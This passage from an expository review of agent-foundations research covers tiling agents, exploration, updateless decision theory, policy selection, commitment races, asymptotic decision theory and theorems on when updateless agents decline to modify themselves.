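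4. The agent trusts its later estimates, even after assuming that it takes a certain action now. If φ is the sentence "I take x on turn n − 1", then Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U) | φ) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ), where U is the utility.

Now suppose that on turn n − 1 the agent is about to take action x, and that it strictly prefers handing over to a rival to remaining a maximiser. It can reason about turn n as follows:

1. If I remain a maximiser, my later self will choose the best available combination of action and successor. One of its options will be to copy the rival's action and successor.
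2. Its choice will therefore be worth at least as much as copying the rival.
3. Because the environment is fair and my later self will know the rival's move, copying the rival is worth as much as letting the rival act.
4. So on turn n, I will value "the maximiser acts" at least as highly as "the rival acts".
5. I trust that later estimate, so I should rank them the same way now.

This contradicts the assumption that the agent prefers the rival. If the agent also breaks ties in favour of remaining a maximiser, it never hands over control.

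On turn n − 1, the agent needs to know only that its later self will have found out what the rival does on turn n, not what that move will be. The later self could copy the rival's choice of successor along with its move, but the same argument applies on turn n, so it has no reason to give up control then either. It can copy that one move and decide again on the next turn.

An agent can carry out a long plan by copying, turn by turn, a program that follows the plan. It can still abandon the plan if something better comes up. It conditions only on its next action, so it never has to estimate the probability of a whole sequence of actions. If it also conditioned on choosing a particular successor, the event would be much less probable. With two actions and 1,000 possible successors, an action has an average probability of 1/2, while a combination of action and successor averages 1/2,000.

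### The hamster dance

In Appel's example of an agent that cannot compute the move, the environment rewards the hamster dance. The agent is fairly sure it remembers the steps, but another program would certainly perform them correctly.

Suppose a correct move is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and the agent is 90% sure that the correct next move is to raise its left arm. Raising the left arm is then worth 0.9, while having the dance program make the move is worth 1. If the agent can run the dance program before it has to move, it can copy the result and also get 1, so it has no reason to become the dance program.

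If the agent cannot run the program in time, it expects to gain 0.1 by handing over control. The environment is fair, since it rewards the dance no matter who performs it. The agent has a reason to replace itself only because another program has information that the agent can't get in time.

### Predictors and fairness

The first assumption rules out some ways of evaluating actions. Suppose the agent plays matching pennies against a very good predictor. It picks heads or tails and wins 1 if the predictor guesses wrong. An agent that follows causal decision theory loses every round, and each time it calculates that the other side of the coin would have won. Eventually it chooses in a way that it can't predict, and it values heads and tails at 1/2 each. But it values "I pick a side" at 0, because it always loses.

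Under evidential decision theory, the agent instead values an action by what it should expect on learning that it takes that action. If it learns that it picks heads, it should expect the predictor to have guessed heads. Heads, tails and "I pick a side" are then all worth 0, as the first assumption requires. Appel's agent conditions on its own action this way.

A commenter on the post points out that Bayes-optimal reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability, would also handle this game. The agent would come to believe that picking a side causes the predictor to guess that side. It can learn this only if its initial beliefs don't make it too cautious about irreversible mistakes.

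Another commenter questioned whether fairness is a separate assumption. If utility depends only on the sequence of actions, the environment seems unable to treat two programs differently when they act alike. Appel replied that the environment could contain a built-in prediction of what a maximiser would do, and penalise that action. Utility would still depend only on actions, but learning that a maximiser takes action x would lower the expected utility of x for every program. The commenter accepted this, taking it to mean that the agent is uncertain about the utility function's output and that this uncertainty must be unrelated to what the maximiser does.

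So an environment that rewards only actions can still be unfair in this sense. To rely on the argument, an agent would need evidence that nothing in its environment depends on a prediction of the agent's design.

### Can the agent trust its later estimates?

The fourth assumption is false in general, as Appel acknowledges. The original post suggests that it holds if, by turn n, the agent is certain of φ exactly when φ is true. The commenter who had questioned the fairness assumption objected that logical inductors do not meet this condition. Some true sentences have no proof, and a logical inductor never becomes certain of them, even in the limit.

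Appel answered that the argument uses the assumption only for sentences like "I take x on turn n − 1". The agent can check such a sentence on the next turn by looking at what it did. The commenter noted that the sentence then has to be settled by turn n, not just eventually. Appel agreed, but later reported being less confident that the assumption holds for every condition that could be substituted for φ.

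The commenter also proposed a weaker replacement, Eₙ₋₁(Eₙ(U | φ)) = Eₙ₋₁(U | φ), in which the later self does the conditioning. Appel explained that this would not complete the proof. The agent first assumes that it takes x and then works out what its later self would estimate, so the condition has to stay outside the later estimate.

The commenter also argued that sequences of actions are easier to search than programs. When the utility function is continuous, an agent can get close to the best sequence by examining finitely many beginnings of sequences, whereas a search through all possible programs never ends. Appel replied that the agent searches only a limited set of programs guaranteed to halt reasonably quickly, and can add more over time. The commenter pointed out that every program in such a set might still be far from the best. The argument would then show that the agent sticks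 with its design, but not that it acts well.

### The conflict with exploration

Exploration breaks the second line of the argument, because an agent that sometimes acts at random does not always choose the best option.

In the hamster dance, suppose the agent can compute every correct move but makes a wrong one 1% of the time to explore. It expects 0.99 per turn from itself and 1 from the dance program, so it should hand over control. Appel suspects a link to a known problem with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward over all computable environments. AIXI is optimal under the distribution it starts with, but AIXI with added exploration is not.

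Without exploration, however, the agent's estimates for untaken actions can become meaningless or self-confirming, like those of the agent that never goes right because it thinks only a cosmic ray could make it do so. The theorems about logical inductors guarantee reliable conditional estimates only for actions whose probabilities sum to infinity over all turns. An agent could meet this condition by exploring with probability 1/n on turn n. It would explore about 14 times in the first million turns and never stop exploring. With probability 1/n², it would explore fewer than two times on average in total, which is not enough.

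According to a comment on the forum post *What Would I Do?*, a logical inductor faces the same trade-off. It has to accept some real failures to avoid false beliefs about actions it does not take. People can often predict a bad outcome without trying the action, because they assume the world follows simple rules. An agent that assumes only that its environment is computable cannot rule out a large reward for diving into a sewer.

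If the maximiser explores less and less often, its loss per turn from exploring shrinks towards zero. But the argument for tiling works only if the maximiser does at least as well as the rival on every turn, and it may do slightly worse on any turn when it has some chance of exploring.

### One program has to out-compute the rest

The agent must run each of its rivals before every choice. If it considers 100 programs and each takes a million steps to choose a move, it needs 100 million steps before it can compare its options. The number of programs also grows as the agent adds the successors that these programs name.

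The agent must therefore be clearly more powerful than every program it might hand control to. Appel calls this unsatisfactory, though substantial progress. In Eisenstat's proof the agent had to list a rival's moves several steps ahead, whereas here its later self computes them one at a time, as it needs them. Appel does not consider the problem of reactive policies fully solved. Programs in the formal set-up take no input, so they do not respond to observations.

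If a rival has as much computing power as the agent, the agent may be unable to finish running it in time. Two such agents also cannot both copy each other's moves, because each would have to wait for the other to choose. We can conclude little from the argument about the successors that motivated the study of tiling, since they are usually supposed to be more capable than the agents that build them. An agent may be right to hand control to a stronger program, as in the hamster dance, but it would need some other reason to trust that program with its goals.

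### From exact equalities to real estimates

Appel's argument requires the four assumptions to hold exactly, whereas a logical inductor's estimates become accurate only in the limit. If the estimates can be off by 0.001, an agent using them may think a rival is better by 0.0005 when the rival is slightly worse. If the agent then hands over control, the mistake can be permanent, because the rival decides who chooses next.

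The argument covers only one turn ahead, so errors may not build up as they do in Eisenstat's chain of c steps. Appel finds this promising but does not prove it. It is also unclear how the agent would handle the procrastination paradox, where it has to press a button eventually but gains by waiting.

Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, raises a different difficulty. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller is safe and gains nothing by paying, but a traveller who would refuse to pay then never gets the lift.

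Appel's agent treats its past as settled when it makes each decision, and Appel is unsure whether it would pay the driver. An updateless agent would choose using the beliefs it had before the driver stopped. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later studied when updateless agents tile.

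## Can an agent choose a way of responding instead of a prediction?

Predicting more usually helps an agent, but it can also do harm. In a variant of Newcomb's problem called agent simulates predictor, the agent has much more computing power than the predictor and can run the predictor's program before it chooses. The payoffs are the usual ones:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects both |
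|---|---|---|
| **Agent takes one box** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent takes both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent computes the predictor's forecast and sees that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever the forecast is. The predictor is too weak to simulate the agent, but it can work out from the agent's code that the agent will reason this way. It therefore predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty, so the agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent that couldn't compute the forecast but was confident it would be right could have taken one box and got $1,000,000.

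Gary Drescher suggested the problem, and Vladimir Slepnev gave a formal model of it in 2011. The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* works through a version based on proof search. The agent searches Peano arithmetic (PA) for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and takes the action in the first proof it finds. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in the stronger system ZFC, and fills the box only if it proves that the agent takes one box.

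1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can reproduce it and prove what the forecast is.
2. If the forecast is one box, PA proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and the agent takes both.
3. If the forecast is both boxes, PA proves that taking both yields $1,000. The agent finds no proof of a higher payoff, so it takes both again.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the box empty.

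The result changes if the two swap methods, so that the predictor searches all PA proofs and the agent searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length. The agent can no longer compute the forecast. But ZFC proves that PA is sound and that PA can reproduce the agent's finite search, so it proves that the forecast will match the agent's choice. The agent then proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, so it takes one box and gets the money.

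In the first version, the agent would do better to decide on one box before looking at the forecast, as long as the predictor could work out that it had.

### Updateless decision theory

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every observation the agent might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) points out that an agent that chooses among policies can always pick the one that acts as if it had updated on its observations. An agent that updates before choosing cannot always act as the best policy would.

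Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai treats the agent as a program S and the world as another program that may call S several times, perhaps once for the agent itself and once inside a predictor. S receives an input x containing everything the agent remembers and observes, then considers how the world program would run if S returned one output or another on x.

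With U for utility and all expected values calculated from the prior, the two versions of UDT are:

- **UDT 1.0:** on input x, take the action a with the highest E(U | S returns a on input x).
- **UDT 1.1:** find the policy π with the highest E(U | S follows π), then take the action π(x).

An ordinary agent would instead choose the action a that maximises E(U | I observe x and take a). It discards every possible world in which it observes something other than x, while UDT keeps those worlds.

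The difference matters in counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, only if the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version, the agent starts with $100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with $100 either way.

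If an agent that updates sees heads, it compares losing nothing with losing $100 and refuses to pay. A UDT agent pays, although it knows it cannot get the $10,000. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a causal decision theorist would agree to pay if asked before the predictor scanned it, but not afterwards. An evidential decision theorist would agree until it learned how the coin landed. Both would therefore like to commit in advance to paying, and a UDT agent acts as if it had already done so.

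UDT refuses some requests for payment. *UDT1.01* (Appel 2024) gives the example of a house with a 1% chance of having termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner would respond by sending $100, but not both. Owners who pay get the letter 99% of the time and lose $199 on average. Owners who refuse get it only when they have termites and lose $100 on average. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because among owners who get the letter, those who pay have no termites. UDT refuses, because paying doesn't make termites any less likely.

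It also matters how the agent evaluates its policies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can release a computer virus that will cost the agent $150 million unless it pays $100 million. The blackmailer releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay, so a policy of refusing prevents the attack. But suppose the blackmailer copied the agent's code long ago and bases the forecast on that copy. An agent that counts only the causal effects of its policy treats the forecast as independent of its choice, and pays. An agent using UDT considers what follows if the program S returns a certain output, in which case the copy returns the same output. Soares and Fallenstein add that nobody has a fully satisfactory formal account of this kind of reasoning.

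### The red and green buttons

UDT 1.0 chooses an action for one observation at a time, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose two copies of a program are in separate rooms, numbered 1 and 2. Each room has a red button and a green one, and each copy gets $10 if the two copies press different colours.

A UDT 1.0 agent in room 1 has to guess what its program does in room 2. If it thinks red and green are equally likely there, each of its buttons has an expected value of $5. If it breaks ties in favour of red, both copies press red and get nothing. UDT 1.1 compares four policies, one for each combination of colours. The two policies that assign different colours to the rooms earn $10 per copy, and both copies select the same one, such as "red in room 1, green in room 2".

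UDT 1.0 can also settle on a poor outcome when the copies need to match. In LessWrong's example, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless it would have chosen the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it thinks it would have chosen $10 with probability above 2/3, choosing $10 looks better. UDT 1.1 always chooses $20. Dai introduced it after finding a counterexample to his assumption that choosing the best action for each input would produce the best overall policy.

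UDT 1.1 requires an enormous amount of computation because there are so many policies. With two possible observations and two possible actions at each of ten steps, an agent can face 1,023 histories, which gives about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ policies. Appel notes that there is no general shortcut, because for any policy there could be an environment that rewards it and punishes all others.

### Choosing a policy at an early stage

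UDT 1.1 ignores observations when it chooses a policy, but this is not enough in the agent-simulates-predictor problem. The predictor's forecast is the output of a computation, so an agent that thinks long enough about its policy will work out the forecast. Thinking longer is then a kind of updating, and the agent has to choose its policy before it works out the forecast.

Abram Demski (2017), in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, describes a way to do this with a logical inductor, the market that sets a price for every mathematical sentence. In round n, the agent does the following:

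1. It runs the market up to an early day f(n), such as log₂ n. For round one million, this is about day 20.
2. Using the prices on that day, it estimates the utility of each policy in a limited set. Each policy is a program that takes the market's prices on day n as input and returns an action.
3. It runs the market up to day n and applies the best policy to the new prices.

In the early stage, the agent therefore chooses a reactive policy, which specifies how it will use what it learns later. One such policy is to take whichever action is best according to the day-n prices, which lets the agent still benefit from thinking longer. In some rounds, the agent also tries a random policy to learn what the policies lead to.

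In the agent simulates predictor problem, suppose the predictor runs the market up to a day g(n) between f(n) and n. The predictor can then reproduce the agent's choice of policy, but the market's early stage, at day f(n), cannot yet compute the predictor's forecast. The early stage learns from earlier rounds that one-box policies go with a full box, so it chooses "take one box, whatever the later prices imply". Even the random trials fit this pattern, because the predictor has enough time to foresee them.

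Demski also considers less exact predictors. If the predictor fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the agent can take both boxes almost 5% of the time and average nearly $1,000,050. If the predictor puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by that probability, each percentage point of two-boxing gains $10 but costs $10,000, so the agent always takes one box.

Policy selection also does well in counterfactual mugging when the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, as long as the agent chooses its policy before it can compute the digit.

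### Too early or too late

The method depends on the choice of f. With f(n) = log₂ n, the agent chooses its policy for round one billion using prices from day 30. If the market can compute the predictor's forecast by day 25, day 30 is too late, and the agent takes both boxes. With f(n) = log₂ log₂ n, the agent uses prices from day 5, which may still be wildly wrong.

An agent could decide at an early stage to wait and select its policy later. But to do that sensibly, it has to recognise at that early stage how poor its beliefs are and know which later information would be harmful.

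An agent may have some information before it can make any choice. In another of Demski's examples, a creator runs an agent only if its code shows that it will plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but prefers it to never existing. It should choose a policy of planting before it knows that it exists, but it cannot do this if its starting axioms already imply its existence.

In a comment on the post, Richard Ngo suggested adding another stage, in which a very early market decides how a slightly later one chooses the policy. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection from harmful information but also give more influence to the very early, unreliable market. Soto thinks the problem has no general solution, because prices that are too early reflect too little information and later ones can reflect too much. An agent could find the right amount only if it already knew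 which information to ignore. Demski would prefer a method that respects human intuitions about this.

A proposal called open-minded updatelessness would let an agent revise its prior when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered, then choose its policy again from the revised prior. The agent would still not update on ordinary observations. These revisions would correct some early mistakes, but the agent would need a way to tell a new possibility from information it should ignore.

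Policy selection also seems to fail in a problem called Troll Bridge, however slowly f grows. An agent gets 5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 10 for crossing safely. A troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses in a round when it is exploring at random, and the agent then gets 0. Demski gives this sketch of an argument:

1. Suppose the early stage has a proof that crossing yields 0.
2. It then chooses a policy of not crossing, so if the agent crosses anyway, it must be exploring.
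3. The troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, so crossing does yield 0.
4. A proof that crossing yields 0 would therefore make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

Once the early stage finds this proof, the agent crosses only when exploring. A smaller f delays this, but as long as f keeps growing, the early stage eventually finds the proof. Paul Christiano doubted the argument and asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's money favored crossing. Demski answered that the trader would lose its money if prices jump to 1 as soon as a proof appears, but conceded that a market whose prices change more slowly might block the argument.

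### Commitment races

A policy-selecting agent benefits from committing early when it meets an agent that reacts to it. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Suppose a driver who swerves gets 0.8, and one who goes straight gets 1 if the other swerves and 0 if they crash. If the first driver commits to going straight and the second finds out in time, the second does best to swerve, getting 0.8 instead of 0, and the first gets 1.

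If both drivers choose their policies before learning anything about each other, both may commit to going straight and get 0. But a driver who waits to learn about the other gives up the advantage of committing first. Daniel Kokotajlo named this problem "commitment races" in 2019. Agents that care about consequences have a reason to commit as early as possible, but the earlier they commit, the less they know about whether their commitments are compatible.

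Demski, who had proposed policy selection, later argued that this is a basic weakness of UDT in games. Choosing a whole policy is harder than choosing a single action, and the race leaves less time to do it. Ignoring observations helps an agent coordinate with versions of itself in other situations, because they all share a prior. But two different agents have no reason to share a prior, so each chooses without knowing what the other would consider a sensible compromise.

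### Simpler games as earlier rounds

Players of a repeated game can learn what to expect from each other, but players of a one-shot game have no earlier rounds to learn from. Demski has proposed that programs playing a one-shot game can learn in a similar way from simpler versions of it, such as versions in which both programs have less computing time. These simpler versions come earlier in what Demski calls logical time, an ordering of computations by what an agent can work out first.

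FairBot searches for proofs, but it can also be described as following a way of responding to its opponent. We can calculate its move by going through a series of imaginary rounds. In each round, "PA proves that the opponent cooperates" counts as true if the opponent has cooperated in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so FairBot starts by cooperating. It continues until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. This strategy for repeated games is called grim trigger. Two FairBots cooperate in every round, while FairBot defects against DefectBot from the second round on. Each program's move in the real game is the action it settles on.

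Vanessa Kosoy, who uses learning theory to study agents, suggested a similar game. Both programs must always have an answer ready, because at each step the game has a fixed chance of ending, and their current answers then count. A program can begin with "cooperate" while it simulates its opponent, then switch to the opponent's answer. If the chance of ending is small enough, two such programs form an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

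But repeated games have many equilibria, including mutual defection in every round. Logical time may explain how programs could learn to cooperate, but not why they would reach that outcome instead of a worse one. An agent might also act differently in the simpler games to influence what others learn from them, just as a player in a real repeated game might build a reputation.

The proposal also conflicts with UDT, since learning from simpler games means updating on the results of computations. Demski tentatively suggests that an agent should ignore its observations when choosing a policy but learn from logic. He finds this uncomfortable, because observations and logic may not be cleanly separable.

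### Inserting agents into models of the environment

Asymptotic decision theory, developed in late 2016, uses models of the environment with an empty place for an agent. Inserting an agent into a model gives a payoff between 0 and 1. In a model of Newcomb's problem, for example, the inserted agent determines both the choice of boxes and the prediction.

The theory starts with a finite list of models and a finite list of candidate agents. On each turn t, it uses a logical inductor as follows:

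1. Insert the theory's own program into each model. Discard the model if the expected payoff differs from the expected real payoff by more than δₜ, a margin that shrinks towards 0.
2. In each remaining model, find the candidate agent with the highest expected payoff.
3. Take the model that promises the most, and act as its best candidate would.

The last step is optimistic, but a model that overestimates the payoff tends to fail the check later. If the agent gets less than the model predicts for the theory's own program, the two payoffs no longer match.

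Choosing a way of responding works well in the agent simulates predictor problem. An ordinary agent based on a logical inductor learns to take both boxes, because a weak predictor can't foresee the agent's rare random trials, so each trial of taking both gains an extra $1,000. Asymptotic decision theory needs no random trials. It inserts each strategy into the correct model, where "always take one box" gets $1,000,000 and "always take both" gets $1,000. However, the theory does not pay in counterfactual mugging. One commenter suggested using little computing power to choose which agent to imitate and then more to run that agent, which is essentially policy selection.

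The list of models has to be finite. Suppose one model predicts that a button will give a shock once and then pay out forever, another predicts two shocks before the payouts, and so on. After any number of shocks, some model still predicts that the next press will pay out, so the agent keeps pressing. Penalising more complicated models might prevent this.

#### Does it crash in chicken?

Researchers set asymptotic decision theory aside for some time because they thought two copies of it would crash in the game of chicken. In a model where the opponent uses the theory and knows which agent it is facing, inserting NeverSwerveBot, which always goes straight, makes the opponent swerve and yields a payoff of 1. The agent therefore imitates NeverSwerveBot, its real opponent does the same, and they crash.

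Appel argued in 2018 that the agent would notice its crashes and discard this model. A commenter replied that the check inserts the theory's own program, not NeverSwerveBot. The model then describes the real match and correctly predicts a crash, so it passes the check.

Appel answered that the original theory allows only continuous models, in which two agents whose actions become the same must also receive the same payoffs. If the theory's program never swerves, a continuous model can't give it 0 while giving NeverSwerveBot 1. The commenter agreed that this requirement excludes the model. But the proof that the theory performs well also relies on continuity, so it doesn't cover games of chicken in which the opponent can tell such agents apart.

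The commenter also considered the original objection ill-posed. The theory's guarantees concern the limit as a parameter ε approaches 0, and there may be no program that computes this limit, in which case no environment could contain the agent. Giving both drivers the same fixed ε makes the problem well-posed.

Appel found another version of chicken in which the theory may do badly. The candidate responses are swerving, going straight, and randomly swerving 90% of the time. One model inserts the candidate into both cars, and the other inserts it into one car and leaves the real agent in the other. Under the first model, the theory recommends swerving 90% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.81. Under the second, it recommends going straight when the opponent is likely enough to swerve.

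The agent apparently ends up following the first model 90% of the time and the second 10%. Its opponent is a copy that switches models at the same time, so they always crash when using the second. The agent averages 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, less than the 0.8 it would get by always swerving, even though both models predict 0.81.

### Which problems should count?

The forum post *Problematic Problems for TDT* introduced problems that specifically disadvantage agents using timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT. In one version, a predictor works out which of two boxes a TDT agent would take and puts $1,000 in the other. One box is shiny, which makes it worth an extra $10.

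If the design inserts fixed choices into a model that holds the prediction constant, the agent ends up taking the shiny box 50.5% of the time, the rate at which both boxes seem to be worth $505. Because the prediction always matches its real choice, the agent never gets the $1,000 and averages $5.05. A program that always takes the plain box averages $505.

The shiny-box problem satisfies the simplest form of the fairness assumption, because any two agents that take the same box get the same payoff. Appel therefore tried a stricter definition, under which an agent must never expect to do better by optimising for a false model of the environment. The shiny-box problem fails this test. If the predictor instead targets whoever is choosing, the problem passes, and every design gets $0 or $10. But Appel found other environments that pass the test and still favour one design over another. It is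 not known whether asymptotic decision theory does as well as the best choice in every model that passes both this test and the theory's own check, but Appel suspects that it does not.

Kosoy argues that researchers should judge an agent only on problems in which it could have learned what it needs to know. The "agent simulates predictor" problem assumes that a much weaker predictor is usually right, even the first time. But a stronger agent can compute the prediction and do the opposite, so the predictor's accuracy depends on whether the agent is willing to be predictable. The agent also needs some reason to believe the predictor is accurate. Kosoy would therefore study repeated encounters, or a population of learning agents that meet in pairs and read each other's code.

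Demski accepts that agents must learn, but thinks they can do much of this learning by reasoning before the first real encounter. For example, a program that knows the rules of chess can improve by playing against itself before it meets an opponent. Others in the debate object to excluding the "agent simulates predictor" problem on the grounds that it is unfair, since some methods seem to solve it without doing worse on other problems.

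Appel uses learning theory to explain why research on UDT has made so little progress. An agent may have to see nearly all 2ⁿ strings of n bits to learn an unknown rule that labels each string "true" or "false", if any rule is possible. Environments that can respond to an agent's entire policy are even more varied, so no agent can learn to do well in all of them. UDT 1.1 avoids this problem only because its prior already contains a huge amount of information about the environment, with no explanation of where that information came from. Appel concludes that researchers need to consider only environments in which an agent can learn how others predict it, when to commit, and when to leave a choice to its later self.

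## Do updateless agents trust their own later decisions?

An agent that uses updateless decision theory (UDT) already does what it would have committed itself to doing, so it seems to have no reason to rewrite its own code. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* gives this as the usual informal argument that UDT tiles. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues try to turn the argument into theorems. They knew of no earlier published tiling theorem for UDT, and they present their own proofs as sketches.

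Their agents maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs, which avoids the Löbian obstacle. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though Armstrong did not prove that any agent tiles. In *Seeking Collaborators*, a call for people to join this research, Demski says he lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough and their solutions look less suspicious.

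### When one decision trusts another

Demski and colleagues divide an agent into moments, each of which makes one decision. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other's decision, even if it could. This depends on which modifications are available, since an agent might reject every change on a short list and still want one that isn't on it. The two moments need not belong to the same agent, so the definition also covers a person deciding whether to trust an AI system.

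In this model, an observation includes everything the agent remembers. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also force the agent to take certain actions at other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot could rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, or only pretend to.

Suppose a robot orders either timber or paint in the morning. In the afternoon it chooses whether to build or decorate, without remembering what it ordered. The payoffs are:

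| | Build | Decorate |
|---|---|---|
| **Order timber** | 10 | 4 |
| **Order paint** | 1 | 6 |

In the morning, the robot can also order timber and rewire itself to build in the afternoon. Under the policy "order timber and rewire, then decorate", the robot will never decorate, because the rewiring overrides that part of the policy. To find out what the robot will do, we replace the self-modifying action with the same action minus the rewiring, "order timber", and replace "decorate" with the forced action, "build". Demski and colleagues call the result, "order timber, then build", the effective policy. It is worth 10.

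If there are several modifications, we repeat the replacement until none are left. We assume that this always ends in a single policy, which rules out endless loops and modifications whose result depends on the order of replacement. We also assume that modifications never fail and that their effects do not depend on the agent's current policy.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

The result for UDT 1.1, which compares whole policies, needs the fairness assumption that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A fair environment can punish agents for walking east, because any agent can walk another way, but it cannot punish them for running on C++ code.

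**Theorem 1. In a fair environment, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy.**

The proof takes three steps:

1. Take any self-modifying policy. Its effective policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy.
2. The two policies therefore have the same effective policy, and by fairness they have the same expected utility.
3. So for every policy that modifies the agent, there is an equally good one that does not.

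The robot can get 10 either by rewiring itself to build or by choosing to build. The theorem allows rewiring in a tie like this, but the robot has no reason to prefer it.

Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 picks the morning and afternoon actions in a single calculation. Under the Vingean principle, an agent should trust a decision it has not yet worked out. Even if the robot repeats the calculation in the afternoon, it does no significant reasoning about its other decisions, so it never has to trust them. Demski and colleagues also think it is infeasible to build a powerful agent that works out every response in one big computation.

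### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, so it can get stuck on a worse combination of actions. Suppose the robot is 90% sure that it orders paint and, independently, 90% sure that it decorates. In the morning, ordering paint has an expected value of 5.5 and ordering timber 4.6. In the afternoon, decorating has an expected value of 5.8 and building 1.9. The robot therefore orders paint and decorates, and gets 6, although ordering timber and building would have given it 10.

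But the robot would do better to order timber and rewire itself to build, which is worth 10. Here UDT 1.0 has a good reason to modify itself, so any tiling theorem has to exclude such cases. The next theorem does so by assuming policy coordination, which means that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent rates each of that policy's actions at least as highly as its own action for the same observation. The stuck robot violates this assumption because it rates ordering timber below ordering paint, even though "order timber, then build" is the better policy.

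**Theorem 2. If the environment is fair and policy coordination holds, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an action that modifies the agent.**

Suppose an updateless agent strictly preferred a self-modifying action to every non-modifying action at some observation, and therefore took it. Fairness implies that the agent's effective policy is exactly as good as its actual policy. Policy coordination then implies that the agent rates the effective policy's action at that observation at least as highly as the self-modifying one. But the effective policy's action does not modify anything, which contradicts the strict preference.

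The proof is valid, but it relies almost entirely on its assumption. Demski and colleagues object that the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed that it considers its own decisions good. The proof includes nothing about how the agent makes those decisions.

### Trusting the decision rule

Their third theorem has the agent reason about its own rule. It needs five assumptions. In the name of the third, "argmax" means the option with the highest value:

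- **Limited self-modification.** A self-modifying action forces exactly one action, at one other observation. The forced action cannot be self-modifying.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth as much as its harmless twin combined with the forced action, when the agent takes that action anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** Consider the best pair of actions for the two observations. If the agent assumes only that its later action will be "whichever one belongs to the best pair", it must expect at least as much as the best pair is worth.
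- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the best later action, judged by itself, is also the later half of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of the decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it takes whichever action UDT 1.0 rates highest, but it need not know which action that is.

**Theorem 3. Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.**

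Let V(a, b) be the expected utility if the agent takes action a now and action b at the other observation, and let V(a) be the expected utility of a alone. Suppose a self-modifying action m has the harmless twin t and forces the later action f. Below, "highest" means the highest value for any present action a that does not modify the agent.

1. V(m) = V(t, f), by fine-grained fairness.
2. V(t, f) ≤ the highest V(a, f), because t is one of the possible actions a.
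3. This is ≤ the highest V(a, b) for any later action b, because f is one of the possible actions b.
4. This is ≤ the highest V(a, "the later action in the best pair"), by faith in joint argmax.
5. This equals the highest V(a, "the later action my rule rates highest"), by action coordination.
6. This equals the highest V(a), because the agent already knows that it follows its rule.

So m is worth no more than the best action that leaves the agent unchanged. From line 4 on, the agent describes its later action only in general terms, which lets it trust that action without knowing what it will be.

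The action coordination assumption excludes the stuck robot, which rates decorating highest in the afternoon even though building is part of the best pair of actions. If the robot were 90% sure that it orders timber, building would be worth 9.1 and decorating 4.2, and the assumption would hold. An earlier version of the theorem had a stricter requirement, that learning one action never changes which other action is best. The robot never meets this requirement, because building is better if it orders timber and decorating is better if it orders paint.

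### Knowing the value before the action

Suppose the robot is about to order timber and has not finished the calculation that will decide its afternoon action. It assigns an 80% probability to "build" and 20% to "decorate". Leaving the afternoon to its rule has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. Rewiring itself to build is worth 10, which is 1.2 more, so the robot prefers to rewire itself.

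Faith in joint argmax rules this out, because it requires the robot to value "timber, then whichever action belongs to the best pair" at 10 or more. The robot can still be unsure whether it will build a shed or a fence, as long as it is sure the result will be worth 10.

Demski and colleagues criticise their own assumption that the agent either knows exactly how good its later action will be or overestimates it, even if it doesn't know what the action is. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. Deep Blue's programmers could expect it to play well, but that is a much looser judgement than an exact value for each move.

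The proof also places one expected value inside another, so the agent needs probabilities about its own probabilities. Paul Christiano and others proposed a framework in 2013 that allows such reasoning without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible, so the theorem would still be unrealistic with it.

The limit on self-modification is also severe because the agent cannot consider a change that leads to further changes. Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could relax this limit considerably, but not remove it for agents that learn. If a modification permanently changes an agent's behaviour, the agent will never have seen all of the modification's consequences at any finite time.

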